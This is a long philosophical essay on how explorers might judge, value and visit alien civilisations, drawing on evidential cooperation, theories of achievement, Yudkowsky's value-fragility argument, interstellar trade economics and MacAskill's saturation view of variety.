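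Nobody can do these calculations for the whole universe. In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, Lukas Gloor suggests simple rules instead, such as helping other cooperators' values considerably when this requires little sacrifice. He warns that people will be tempted to choose rules that suit them. For example, those with popular values may decide that everyone should do whatever benefits the most value systems. Minds with unusual values have no reason to choose that rule, so the people who chose it have little evidence that such minds will help them in return. Gloor thinks a fair rule must give special attention to rare chances to benefit values that are usually hard to help.

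(Nick Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host, powerful beings elsewhere whose norms we might have reason to respect, draws partly on this kind of reasoning.)

### How much a stranger's values should count

Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of ECL*, considers three groups whose values we might include: other humans, evolved aliens, and misaligned AIs that humans or aliens might create. He counts only "universe-wide values", those of people who would care most about what happens beyond our reach if they could affect it enough. Including other humans makes sense even though we can talk to them, because we know their values exist and can easily support them. If a member of one faction stops fighting its rival and works on something both want, her choice is evidence that members of the rival faction on distant planets will do the same. On this reasoning, Rebecca and Christopher could redirect their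 gifts to Oxfam without making a deal.

The weight each group gets depends on how closely its decisions match ours. Suppose two value systems are equally common, and a civilisation with one of them considers giving up 10 units to produce 12 for the other. Doing so is evidence that other civilisations with its own values are also giving up 10 units, and that civilisations with the other values are producing 12 for its values. Let r be the strength of its evidence about the second group as a fraction of its evidence about the first. With very many civilisations on each side, helping benefits its own values only if 12r is more than 10. The benefit would have to exceed 20 units if r were 0.5, and 100 if r were 0.1.

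Finnveden guesses that r is at least 0.1 for people with different values. He would be surprised if we should give the values of random aliens more than half the weight of our own. r could be high because the argument for cooperating is much the same whatever one values. But a decision may be evidence mainly about minds especially similar to one's own, and shared values may be part of that similarity.

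*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which an agent's choices plausibly match those of agents who share its values much more closely than those of agents who don't. If this is right, r is small, and humans would rarely find an opportunity worth taking.

Oesterheld argued that values and decision theory can vary independently, because a decision theory concerns how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. Twenty sadists playing Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of dollars would have the same reason to cooperate as anyone else. Minds with very different values can therefore reason in the same way, but a human's decision to help strangers may still be poor evidence about what a Pebblesorter will decide. The strength of that evidence is what r measures.

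Finnveden would leave most of these decisions to our descendants, who will know much more about which values exist elsewhere. But waiting carries the risk that the postal worker example illustrated. On evidential decision theory, people can have this kind of influence only over things they haven't yet learned. Our descendants would therefore lose their reason to cooperate if they learned the distant civilisations' decisions before making their own.

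## Recognising another civilisation's achievements

Unlike partners that never meet, the explorers in the rebuilt galaxy can see everything another civilisation makes, but they still have to decide whether any of it is an achievement. Suppose they find a ring of mirrors, thousands of kilometres wide, that throws a slowly changing pattern of light onto a dead moon. An explorer who calls the ring a great achievement might mean that it took difficult and skilful work, that it does what its makers wanted, or that it is worth having.

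These three judgements can disagree. A well-planned art theft takes skill and hard work and gives the thieves what they wanted, but most people would rather it hadn't happened. Biko's heap of 91 precious stones was a failure by the Pebblesorters' own standard, though a human might be delighted to own it.

### Effort and competence

The philosopher Gwen Bradford explains in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016) that an achievement is a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product can be worthless. Standing on top of Everest has no value in itself, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay achieved something great by climbing there. A passenger who reached the summit by helicopter would not have achieved much. Winning the lottery is not an achievement because it takes no competence, but luck can contribute to an achievement, as it did in the development of penicillin.

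According to von Kriegstein's *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016), Bradford holds in her book on achievement that difficulty depends only on how much intense effort the agent makes. On her account, mild effort never adds up to difficulty, however long it lasts. An agent is competent if she has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring about the product. Building a robot requires more such beliefs than tying a shoe.

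A task can be hard for one agent and easy for another. Tying his shoes is an achievement for a man with one arm. The explorers therefore can't tell from the ring alone how hard it was to make, because the builders may have put it up as easily as most people tie their shoes. They would learn more from its history, especially if they found abandoned attempts or records of builders who had tried to make one and given up. They would also want to know whether the builders understood what they were doing. A spider spins an intricate web but presumably has few beliefs about why it holds. If the builders redesigned the ring when they ran short of some material, they probably understood it.

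Von Kriegstein objects that on Bradford's view, Michael Phelps's Olympic gold was no more of an achievement for him than swimming a mile in an hour was for a third-grader. Dunkle, in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, measures difficulty by how hard others would have to work to compete, so effortless virtuosos and lucky winners can have achievements too. The explorers might find this easier to apply, because they could try to build a ring themselves. But they would have to decide who the "others" are, since a ring that no human engineer could build might be a beginner's exercise for the builders.

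### The paperclip factories

Suppose a paperclip maximiser has built a factory that turns a whole asteroid belt into paperclips, after discarding thousands of designs. It clearly knew what it was doing, but whether it made an effort is less clear. Von Kriegstein notes that Bradford leaves effort undefined and sometimes writes as if it means overcoming some inner resistance. The maximiser wants only paperclips, so it has no such resistance. But people absorbed in their work don't have to force themselves either, and they can work extremely hard. If that counts as effort, the maximiser's search for a design probably does too. On Dunkle's measure, the factory passes if rivals would have struggled to match it. Anyone can also confirm that it succeeds by its maker's standard by counting the paperclips.

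Bradford thinks achievements have some value whatever they produce, which complicates the question of whether the factory is worth having. She believes it is good for human beings to exercise their most characteristic capacities, which she thinks include the will as well as reason. Difficult work exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason. If a marathon is worth running even though crossing a line has no value, perhaps the maximiser's long search was worth something too.

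*Artificial achievements* raises a similar problem about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The paper argues that the win has all the essential features of an achievement on Bradford's account. But Bradford explains the value of achievements by distinctively human capacities, so this one may have no value. The same reasoning would make everything the builders did valueless just because they aren't human, which is hard to believe. A defender of Bradford could say that will and reason are worth exercising in any creature that has them. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that she relies too heavily on the will, and that an achievement may express any of a range of capacities. On this view, the builders' achievements could express talents that humans lack, but somebody would have to say which of those talents are worth having.

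Even on a generous reading, there is little to admire in a galaxy of these paperclip factories. Bradford points out that learning to drive is an achievement, but routine driving isn't. Once the maximiser has found its best design, it will copy it, and building the billionth factory will take no more ingenuity than routine driving does. The galaxy would then contain one achievement, or perhaps a few thousand, and an enormous number of unused paperclips. If the maximiser has no experiences, it is also doubtful that the first factory made anyone's life better.

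Some achievements are worse than useless, such as a maximiser's dismantling of inhabited planets for their iron. Bradford accepts that evil achievements are still achievements. On her view, the skilful work keeps its value, the evil product keeps its disvalue, and combining them adds further disvalue. Von Kriegstein observes that an impressive enough atrocity could still be good overall on this view, and that Bradford works to avoid similar conclusions elsewhere. The explorers can avoid this problem by reporting their judgements of the engineering and the killing separately, without using one to offset the other.

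### Proofs, pictures and courts

How much the explorers must have in common with the makers to recognise an achievement depends on the kind of achievement. Checking a proof requires very little in common, because anyone who can follow the logic can verify each step without caring about the result. If a Pebblesorter proved that there is no largest correct heap, human mathematicians would recognise Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. But they couldn't determine from the logic alone which theorems are worth proving. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand is hard, and the answer may be right, but few mathematicians would want to read it. They prefer results that explain something or connect distant subjects, and the makers may prefer something else.

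The explorers can judge engineering by testing it. If a cable carries current without loss, it does so no matter who tests it. But to know whether a machine succeeds by its makers' standard, they have to know what it was for. A tower that falls down after exactly a hundred years might have been badly built, or it might have been designed to mark the time by falling.

Art is harder to judge, partly because makers design it for their own senses. An instrument could convert an ultraviolet painting into colours humans can see, or slow down a song that was too high for human ears, but colours that clashed in the original might not clash after the conversion. The explorers may also need to share some feelings with the artist. A species whose parents never meet their young might work out how an elegy for a child is put together without being moved by it. To learn whether a work succeeds by the builders'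 standard, the explorers could ask builders who had never met to pick the best works. If they made the same choices, they would probably be applying a common standard, even if the explorers couldn't see what it was.

With institutions, the third judgement depends almost entirely on shared terminal values. Suppose a court has settled every dispute on a planet for ten thousand years. The explorers can see that this was difficult, and the inhabitants may be well satisfied. But if the inhabitants are like Darwin's imagined hive-people, the court's main work might be to identify brothers and have their sisters kill them. Humans could then think the court should be abolished, even if they admired its record-keeping.

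Explorers who look only for monuments will also miss achievements that leave nothing a visitor would notice from orbit, such as raising a family and subsistence farming. Bradford counts both as achievements because they are difficult and take competence.

### Whether aliens would like Bach

People who design messages to the stars need something that any recipient would recognise, and many of them start with mathematics. Lemarchand (2008), in *Counting on Beauty*, wants to add beauty. He proposes the golden section, which divides a line so that the shorter part is to the longer as the longer is to the whole. The ratio is

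(√5 − 1) / 2 ≈ 0.618

The golden section is closely related to the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The ratio of each number to the next approaches the golden section.

His message would open with the first thirteen Fibonacci numbers, repeated over and over. The last three are 89, 144 and 233. The main signal would then have

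89 × 144 × 233 = 2,986,128

on-off pulses. Recipients who noticed the connection could arrange the pulses as 144 pictures, each 89 by 233, and play them as a short film. The whole block has sides in almost exactly the proportions 0.618 to 1 to 1.618.

Lemarchand thinks other species will know the golden section because it appears in sunflowers, seashells and spiral galaxies, and because human artists have used it since the Parthenon. Sceptics have long disputed several of these examples, including the Parthenon and the nautilus shell. Sunflowers are a better example, but they only give us a reason to expect that aliens have encountered the ratio. Aliens might still not find it beautiful, since humans know many ratios that they don't find beautiful.

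Lemarchand also gives an argument against his own approach. Newton and Einstein meant different things by "mass", and the philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought that such differences could leave two scientific traditions with no common standard for settling their disputes. Humans and aliens might differ much more. Lemarchand answers that we need only consider aliens who can build radio or laser transmitters, and that they must think enough like us to be comprehensible. This is a good reply about physics, but it is weak about beauty because aliens wouldn't need to like symmetry to build a working transmitter. He accepts that message designers may be unable to escape the biases of their culture and species, and may never know how much these biases mislead them.

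His remarks on the physicist Paul Dirac suggest a better argument. Dirac thought that a mathematically beautiful theory was more likely to be correct than an ugly one that fitted some of the data. If he was right, species that enjoyed beautiful theories might do better physics, so advanced civilisations might tend to share this taste. But physicists may have learned to find a theory beautiful when it resembles ones that have already succeeded, and the builders could have learned their taste in a similar way from different successes.

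Others have suggested music. Moskowitz's *If Aliens Exist, They Will Probably Love Bach* (2010) reports on a conference about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Douglas Vakoch, who worked on interstellar messages at the SETI Institute, said that an older civilisation would have little to learn from our science but might be curious about our art. He expected aliens to have trouble understanding it, so he favoured works built on mathematical patterns. Pierre Schwob, who created an online archive of classical music, proposed Bach's *Goldberg Variations*. He thought any civilisation would find them extraordinarily beautiful, but added that we have no idea what aliens would appreciate.

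His second thought seems sounder. Every third variation, up to the twenty-seventh, is a canon, in which one part imitates another after a delay, and the pitch interval between the two parts widens by one step each time. A species without ears could discover this from the score. It could reasonably conclude that Bach had set himself a hard task and carried it out, and so reach the first two judgements without enjoying the music. When someone in the audience asked about Lady Gaga, Schwob said he wouldn't even go there. Her songs are full of regular patterns too, so the choice of Bach probably owed something to human taste.

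### One perfect experience, for ever

The explorers may share most of a civilisation's values but not all of them. Yudkowsky thinks one missing value could make a future almost worthless. In *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, he argues that a future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth".

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value except the desire not to do the same thing over and over might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not what the feelings are about. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. A third might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure that this is possible. He thinks boredom isn't the only value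 whose absence would do so much damage, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored. A mind that never tries anything new will miss better options, but that is a reason to explore for a while and then stick with the best thing found. A mind that expected to live for a billion years could spend the first thousand testing experiences and the remaining 99.9999% of its life repeating the best one. Humans want novelty for its own sake because natural selection made us value as an end something that was useful as a means.

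Explorers who came upon such a mind might agree that the experience was magnificent and that designing it took great skill. They might even want to have it once. Their doubts would be about the billionth replay, and those doubts depend on how different values combine. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of ten values, and it scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on novelty. If its worth is the average of the scores, it gets 0.9. If its worth is their product, it gets

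1⁹ × 0 = 0

Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive for values that seem to multiply rather than add. A discovery that nobody experiences seems to lose much more than half of what was good, and so does the experience of discovery when nothing has been discovered. But he doesn't show that most human values work this way.

Oesterheld agrees that human values are somewhat fragile, but he complains that the thesis doesn't say how fragile they are or how accurately a mind must inherit them. He says a world of repetitive happiness may be boring but is still much better than a world full of suffering with nothing to make up for it. He admits that this view may reflect the priority he gives to preventing suffering.

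The two positions are more compatible than they seem. If the best possible future is worth 100, an empty universe 0 and a horrible future −100, then an endless replay worth 1 has lost 99% of what was possible, as Yudkowsky fears, but is still 101 points better than the horrible future. Yudkowsky and Oesterheld would really disagree if Oesterheld thought the replay was worth 50. An explorer who compares every civilisation with the best possible future will dismiss nearly all of them, probably including her own.

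Taken literally, Yudkowsky's thesis would also condemn every alien civilisation, since none has inherited anything from human morals. He can hardly intend this, since he is mainly worried that humans will hand the future to a machine with the wrong goals, and in the same essay he welcomes the idea of a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share. An alien species might also have acquired enough of the important values independently.

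### Strange galaxies and empty ones

In *Cosmopolitan value*, Yudkowsky explains how he can welcome such a galaxy and still reject one full of paperclips. An alien civilisation might at first seem so bizarre that we could find little in it to value, but if we really understood it and tried to widen our concern, we might see that it was worth as much as our own. He notes that people have often found strangers' ways repugnant or confusing, and later learned that the strangers had good things of their own. A cosmopolitan expects this to keep happening and gives unfamiliar ways of life some credit in advance.

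Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to let AIs find their own path usually share his values but make different predictions. They imagine a galaxy of interesting strangers. He expects that if they saw what a paperclip maximiser did with a galaxy, and understood it completely, they would be as horrified as he is. Even if cosmopolitanism is only a human value, human explorers can use it to judge what they find.

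Variety alone isn't enough to make a galaxy worth having. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents Soares's parable about an AI that fills the galaxies with puppet shows. No two puppets say quite the same thing, so the shows are extremely complex, but nobody watches them and the AI has no feelings. Explorers who had learned from the boredom example to look for novelty would find an endless supply of it in these shows.

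A character in the parable points out that humans would look just as monotonous to a titanium-cube maximiser, because we would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy people leading varied lives and never spare one for cubes. The cube maximiser might understand all of this and still see nothing worth having. Neither side would be rejecting the other out of misunderstanding. For the explorers, then, a rejection is correct if they would stand by it with a full understanding of what they were rejecting, whether or not the builders agree.

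### Telling a misunderstanding from a correct rejection

Nobody understands everything about another civilisation, so the explorers need signs that they understand enough. One sign is that they can predict the builders' judgements. An explorer could be shown twenty pairs of light patterns and asked which pattern in each pair the builders prefer. If she guessed, she would have only about a 2% chance of getting fifteen or more right. If she does no better than chance, she is in no position to call the patterns worthless, because she can't yet see a difference that matters to the builders. A good score is less conclusive, since she may have learned a rule without understanding its point.

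She could also try to defend the ring as a builder would. Yudkowsky mentions the Ideological Turing Test, which people pass if they can state an opponent's view so well that its supporters take them for one of them. If builders find her defence wooden or slightly off, she is probably missing something. She would soon be able to defend the paperclip maximiser's work perfectly, by saying that there are now more paperclips. A defence that short is suspicious but not decisive, because people who defend pleasure also run out of reasons fairly quickly, and a listener who had never felt any might think they had said nothing.

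It helps if the explorers can say what is missing. "Nobody is there to enjoy it" is a claim about the world that they could discover is false, whereas "it's ugly" may only express how they feel. If the puppets turned out to have feelings, for example, the explorers would have to reconsider the puppet shows. If no discovery could change their rejection, the cause may be a real difference in terminal values, or the explorers may have stopped looking. They should be especially wary of rejecting something when they stand to gain from doing so, for instance because they want the mirrors for scrap.

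Some explorers might live among the builders for years and come to love the light patterns. This would be evidence that the other explorers had missed something, though the patterns might just be addictive. The evidence would be stronger if the explorers who loved the patterns could help people at home see some of the appeal without years of exposure.

A rejection that survives long study deserves more trust than a first impression, but perhaps less than the explorers would like. Suppose that 70% of first rejections are misunderstandings, that a fifth of these survive ten years of close study, and that 95% of correct rejections do. The chance that a surviving rejection is correct is then

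(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.67

so the explorers would still be wrong about one time in three. These figures are invented, and the history that suggests a high rate of early mistakes is entirely about humans misjudging other humans. First rejections of aliens might be correct more often, because the two species may really have less in common. But the misunderstandings that did occur would probably last longer, because the explorers would have less of their own experience to correct them with.

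## When visiting another civilisation would be worth it

Suppose the explorers decide that the ring of mirrors is a great achievement and that its light patterns are worth seeing. They still have to tell people at home whether to come. Plenty of good things don't justify a journey of centuries, and something that isn't an achievement at all might. An astronomer, for example, might happily travel that long to watch a star collapse.

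### What visitors and hosts need

A tourist has to want something for its own sake that the visit itself provides, such as novelty, knowledge or company. She must also understand enough of what is there to get it. If she wants novelty, she may need to understand very little, because she can enjoy a strange pattern of light without knowing its purpose. If she wants company, she and the civilisation's builders must be able to hold a conversation.

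The hosts must tolerate visitors, which even a paperclip maximiser would do if it gained nothing by harming them. Suppose the visitors' ship contains 1,000 tons of steel, and visitors bring another 100 tons every year as an entrance fee. If the maximiser seizes the ship, nobody will come again. If it discounts the future by 5% a year, the fees it would lose are worth

100 / 0.05 = 2,000 tons

to it now, so it will leave the ship alone. If it discounted by more than 10% a year, it would take the ship. A visitor who wants company needs more than this from her hosts, since they must also be willing to talk to her.

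Two paperclip maximisers could trade iron for fuel, but neither would visit the other out of curiosity, however safe the journey. One might send an inspector to check that the other was keeping the bargain, or to copy a better machine, but only for the sake of making more paperclips. It would call the inspector home once the steel she used up could make more paperclips than what she learned.

### How strange the destination should be

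A destination can be too familiar to be interesting or too strange to understand. As an illustration, let s be the share of what is there that a visitor can understand, and suppose that the remaining share, 1 − s, is new to her. If novelty is worth nothing to her unless she can take it in, and understanding is worth nothing if she has seen it all before, the worth of the visit might vary as

s × (1 − s)

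This is 0.09 when s is 0.1, rises to 0.25 when s is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 when s is 0.9.

Something similar happens when companies learn from each other. Nooteboom, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Cognitive Distance and Absorptive Capacity*, treat what a firm learns from a partner as the product of two quantities. The firm's ability to absorb the partner's knowledge falls as the two become more different, and the novelty of that knowledge rises. If d is the distance between them and the other letters are positive constants,

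learning = (a₁ − a₂d) × (b₁ + b₂d)

The study found the predicted inverted U, with firms innovating most when their partners were moderately different from them. Distance helped much more when firms were seeking radically new technology than when they were refining what they had. An earlier version, *Optimal cognitive distance and absorptive capacity* (2005), used data from 994 alliances and suggested that firms which already know a lot need more distant partners to find anything new. Well-travelled civilisations might likewise need stranger destinations. But the study measured differences in technological knowledge between human-run firms, so it provides little evidence about differences in values.

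The model's main fault is that it uses s to measure both how much the visitor understands and how much she already knows. These can vary independently, because understanding may depend on shared logic rather than shared values, as it does with proofs. Suppose shared logic lets her understand 80% of what she finds, however unfamiliar it is. If s now measures only familiarity, a visit is worth 0.8 × (1 − s).

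| Share already familiar | Worth if visitors understand only what is familiar in kind | Worth if visitors understand 80% of everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

In the last column, the strangest destination is the best one to visit. That column probably fits trips to study proofs and machines better than it fits trips to hear elegies.

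Understanding is also fixed in the model, although visitors learn. If they learn by connecting new things with things they already understand, s will grow at a rate proportional to s × (1 − s). A visitor who starts by understanding 1% of what is there will take only about twice as long to reach 50% as one who starts at 10%. Explorers who can stay for decades therefore need only a little common ground to begin with, but they do need some, because a visitor who understands nothing has nothing to connect new things with and can't start learning.

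They could also bring familiar people and things with them. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes a popular belief that human tourists take their own society along in a "tourist bubble". People usually mean this as a complaint, but a few friends and some decent food might allow a human to spend thirty years among the builders.

### Whether company is worth the stars it costs

Soares thinks it would probably be good for humans to meet aliens some day, even though the aliens would hold galaxies that humans could otherwise have used. He suspects this may be true even of aliens with no experiences, such as a species of crystal formations. If the species had an extraordinary history and a very strange culture, and was fascinating to talk to, he finds it plausible that humans would, on reflection, prefer a universe with it in it.

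To see what this assumes about human values, suppose that humans could have 100 galaxies to themselves, or 50 if aliens had the other 50. Let each human galaxy be worth 1 by human standards and each alien galaxy a, and let E be the worth of the encounter. Sharing is better if

50 + 50a + E > 100

which means that E must be greater than 50 × (1 − a). If an alien galaxy is worth half as much as a human one, the encounter has to be worth 25 galaxies. If the crystals' galaxies are worth almost nothing to us, it has to be worth nearly 50. Soares expects most of the value in a shared universe to come from the humans and from the two species' dealings with each other, so he can't be relying on a high value of a. He must think that humans care a great deal about company and novelty for their own sake, or that the last 50 galaxies would add much less than the first 50.

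He also thinks humans may value fairness enough to be glad that the aliens have their share. But if humans had three times as many stars as the aliens, he doubts that humans should give away a third of their stars to make the shares equal.

His evidence is mostly that people find the idea thrilling. He treats this excitement, and science fiction's long interest in alien minds, as a fallible clue to what we would want after reflection. It does seem to be some evidence that we care about meeting other minds. But fascination with something doesn't show that we would give up a galaxy for more of it, since people are also fascinated by shipwrecks and murders.

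Someone who thinks that only experiences have value would value the crystals only for what their conversation did for humans. She may then find it hard to answer an objection raised in replies to Soares, that we could design better companions than we would meet by chance. Without giving up any galaxies, we could design companions who had feelings, wished us well and were strange to just the right degree, whereas those we met by chance might be the ant-people.

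Real aliens would know things that no designed companion could. They could tell us what happened in a part of the universe we have never seen, and they would show what a mind can become without any human influence. Some people might also value being liked by somebody who didn't owe them its existence. The chance of being surprised is a weaker reason to visit, because designed minds can surprise their designers, as chess programs already do. Designers who wanted stranger companions could run simulated evolution from random beginnings, although a decent designer might refuse if many of the creatures along the way would suffer.

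The objection is therefore quite persuasive if travellers want amusement, but much less so if they want knowledge. If they want company, its strength depends on whether they would be content with friends made to order, and people would probably disagree about that.

### Sending descriptions instead

Even people who would love to know about the builders might prefer to read about them at home. The economist Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, a paper he wrote in 1978 partly as a joke, expects round trips between trading planets to take several hundred years. Less time passes for the traveller, because

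time on the ship = time on the planets × √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the ship's speed and c is the speed of light. If the builders' planet is 100 light years away and the ship flies at 99% of the speed of light, a round trip takes 202 years by the planets' clocks but only about 28 by the ship's.

Krugman asks which clock a merchant should use to work out the interest on her cargo. He shows that it is the planets', because she could have bought a bond at home instead, and the bond would have grown in value for 202 years however few the merchant lived through. At 2% a year, each dollar would have become

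1.02²⁰² ≈ 55 dollars

so the goods she brings home must be worth about 55 times what she spent on the voyage. Even if ships cost nothing to run, the relative prices of goods on the two planets would never become equal. A tourist could do rather well out of the same arithmetic by leaving her savings in the bank, if she didn't mind that everyone she knew would be dead when she got back.

Few cargoes could be valuable enough to justify an interstellar voyage. Scientific American's *Krugman’s Theory of Interstellar Trade* points out that nobody would ship metals or water between stars, since the same elements are available almost everywhere. It suggests trading things unique to one world, such as its animals, art and ideas, and predicts that the biggest market would be in things people can transmit, including software, music and mathematics. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon told Vice that we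 might learn music from aliens rather than physics, and that people imagine learning physics because most of those who speculate about it are scientists.

A signal would make the round trip in 200 years, only slightly faster than the merchant's ship, which would take 202. But sending a signal uses far less energy, and the sender keeps a copy of what they send, such as a song. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes at least 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, roughly what humanity now uses in eight hours.

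She may have trouble getting paid. Marginal Revolution's *How easy would it be to trade with aliens?* discusses a worry that nobody could enforce a contract or a copyright on a civilisation 20 light years away. It answers that each side could keep sending for as long as the other did, provided that signals weren't too slow or messages too dangerous. But signals would be slow. If the aliens stopped sending, we wouldn't notice for 20 years, and our last message would take another 20 to reach them, so they would get 40 years of material for nothing. Staying at home also wouldn't protect anyone from a dangerous message. The post mentions a film in which aliens hide genetic instructions in an innocent-looking transmission and humans grow the results.

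The convenience of signals might explain why we have met no one. *On the Question of Interstellar Travel* suggests that other civilisations could all be talking to one another and feel no need to go anywhere. It accepts only colonisation, survival and exploration as legitimate motives for interstellar travel, so tourism would have to count as exploration.

Soares's estimate of the distances seems to strengthen the case for signals further. He thinks the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light years away, because closer ones would have spread to Earth before humans evolved. At that distance, a tourist travelling at 99% of the speed of light would spend at least 14 million years on the ship. Tourism might have to wait until two expanding civilisations shared a border, when their outermost settlements could be a few light years apart.

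### What only a visitor could find

Some civilisations will never send us a description of themselves. *Xenology*, a book on the study of extraterrestrial life, notes that radio can't reach an intelligent society without electronics, but that such a society might have biological, chemical or social techniques that would be fascinating to watch. Its members might also not know that anyone was interested in them.

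Civilisations that do send descriptions will choose what to include. Pebblesorters would presumably send a long list of correct heaps, but might not think to mention the colours of the stones, which a human visitor would notice at once. A visitor could also ask more questions. Two civilisations 100 light years apart can exchange five questions and answers in a thousand years, and a visitor could exchange more than that in her first hour. If understanding grows in small steps that each depend on the last, this difference may matter more than the size of any archive.

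Being there seems less important for looking at things. With a detailed enough description, people at home could build a perfect copy of the ring and visit that. They would miss only seeing the original, which matters to many humans, as the crowds around famous paintings show. A species that saw no difference between an original and a perfect copy would have one less reason to travel.

A traveller might go as a signal. SelfAwarePatterns' *What if we could send humans anywhere at the speed of light* (2013) quotes a proposal by the astronomer Seth Shostak to transmit the human genome and let aliens build a person from it. The genome has about 3.3 billion base pairs. At 2 bits per pair, that comes to about 0.8 gigabytes, which a transmitter could send in minutes. But the aliens would get a newborn baby with no memories, who had not agreed to go. The traveller herself would arrive only if the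 signal also included a recording of her mind, if that is possible. She would then depend on her hosts for far more than toleration, because they would have to build her body and could do whatever they liked with the recording.

### Whether variety is good in itself

The reasons given so far for visiting strange civilisations are that visitors enjoy them or learn from them. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) that variety also makes a world better in itself. He compares a world where a vast number of people live excellent and very different lives with a world of the same number of exact copies of the best-off person from the first. He thinks the varied world is better, but almost every prominent theory of population ethics implies the opposite.

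To see why, suppose we raise everyone in the varied world to the welfare level of its best-off person. Under nearly every theory, this is an improvement. The improved world has exactly the same welfare levels as the world of copies, so a theory based only on those levels must rank the two equally. Under such a theory, the world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world.

MacAskill's alternative treats all the possible kinds of experience as a map lit by small lamps. A good experience brightens its own spot and a little of the area around it, but each further near-copy adds less light than the one before. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus a similar total for bad ones. In his simplified version, a region that receives an amount x of welfare has a brightness of

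x / (x + 1)

Suppose each of ten galaxies adds 1 to x in the region where its inhabitants' experiences lie. Suppose also that humans, builders and minds designed by humans each occupy a separate region.

| Who has the ten galaxies | Total brightness |
| --- | --- |
| Humans have all ten | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 |
| Humans have six and builders with feelings have four | 6/7 + 4/5 ≈ 1.66 |
| Humans have six and unfeeling builders have four | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
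| Humans have five and minds they designed have five | 5/6 + 5/6 ≈ 1.67 |

On these figures, Soares is right that humans should be glad to share with aliens who have feelings. He is wrong about the crystals, unless talking to them gave humans enough new kinds of experience to make up for the loss. Designed companions would be worth as much as the builders, provided their designers could think of minds as different from our own. The figures also make sharing look more attractive than MacAskill would expect in practice, because he prefers a version in which near-copies lose little of their value until there are astronomical numbers of them. Until then, ten galaxies of humans would be worth about as much as six of humans and four of builders.

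A visit to another civilisation adds value only by creating experiences that neither species would have had alone, such as a human's first sight of the patterns or a builder's bewilderment at the human. A builder's delight in its mirrors has value whether or not a human ever hears of it, so that delight is not in itself a reason to visit. The millionth tourist to have much the same experience would add very little.

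MacAskill accepts that we like variety partly because it helps us explore and learn, and partly because we are unsure what is valuable and would rather not bet everything on one kind of life, but he still thinks the world of copies is worse. He points out that most of us would fill an enormously long life with many different joys rather than one joy repeated, even if we could never get bored. This shows that humans value variety within a life, but it is less clear that it should persuade a builder if, as Yudkowsky believes, natural selection happened to give us our taste for novelty.

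A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that, on this view, your wellbeing matters less if other people have already had the same kind. MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is that it has difficulty handling very bad worlds. If near-copies of a bad experience also count for less and less, then in a world that already contains enough of some torment, one new and barely pleasant life could outweigh any additional amount of it.

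Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* disagrees with him about why variety is valuable. It holds that variety creates value through discovery, as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about, and that nobody could write this knowledge down and add it up. If so, explorers might gain a good deal from living among the builders and arguing with them about mirrors, but little from just knowing that they exist.

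## Whose values count when we are unsure what is valuable

Soares and MacAskill both judge a shared universe by their own standards, but the builders have standards too. Suppose humans hold a galaxy that they plan to fill with happy people, and the builders ask for it because its stars are the right colour for their mirrors. The explorers need to know how much the builders' preference for mirrors should matter to humans before they can advise on whether to cede the galaxy.

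### Evidence, wishes and prudence

The builders' values might be evidence of what is valuable. Their wishes might also matter in themselves, whether or not the things they wish for are any good. Or it might be prudent to honour their values because of what would happen otherwise. One of these reasons can apply without the others. Suppose the builders died out a million years ago and left instructions that nobody should move the mirrors. The explorers have nothing to fear from them, and people disagree about whether the wishes of the dead still count, but the builders' opinion of the mirrors is as good evidence as it ever was. A living paperclip maximiser's preference is no evidence that paperclips are worth having, but the explorers might be wise to accommodate the maximiser if it is well armed.

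How much the builders' opinion should count as evidence depends on how they came by it. Suppose an explorer thinks there is a 10% chance that the light patterns have some value humans have missed. She also thinks the builders would be 80% likely to prize the patterns if they had this value and 20% likely to prize them if they didn't. Learning that they do prize them should raise her estimate to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

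If natural selection would have given the builders a taste for shiny things in either case, as Street's argument about evolution suggests, her estimate should stay at 10%.

Realists can at least say that there is a moral truth for the builders to have found. Bostrom (2024) asks in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* why humans, with their peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be better at finding moral truths than a typical advanced civilisation, which would know far more than we do about nearly everything else. Anti-realists need to explain what else the builders' values are evidence of. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that anti-realists can usually replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection.

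On that translation, the builders can tell an explorer something about ethics only if their reflection resembles hers. A species that began with human tastes and then spent a million years trying every kind of pleasure could probably tell her much about what she would come to want. The Pebblesorters have also reflected, and they were right to give up on heaps of 91, but she learns nothing from this about what she would come to want.

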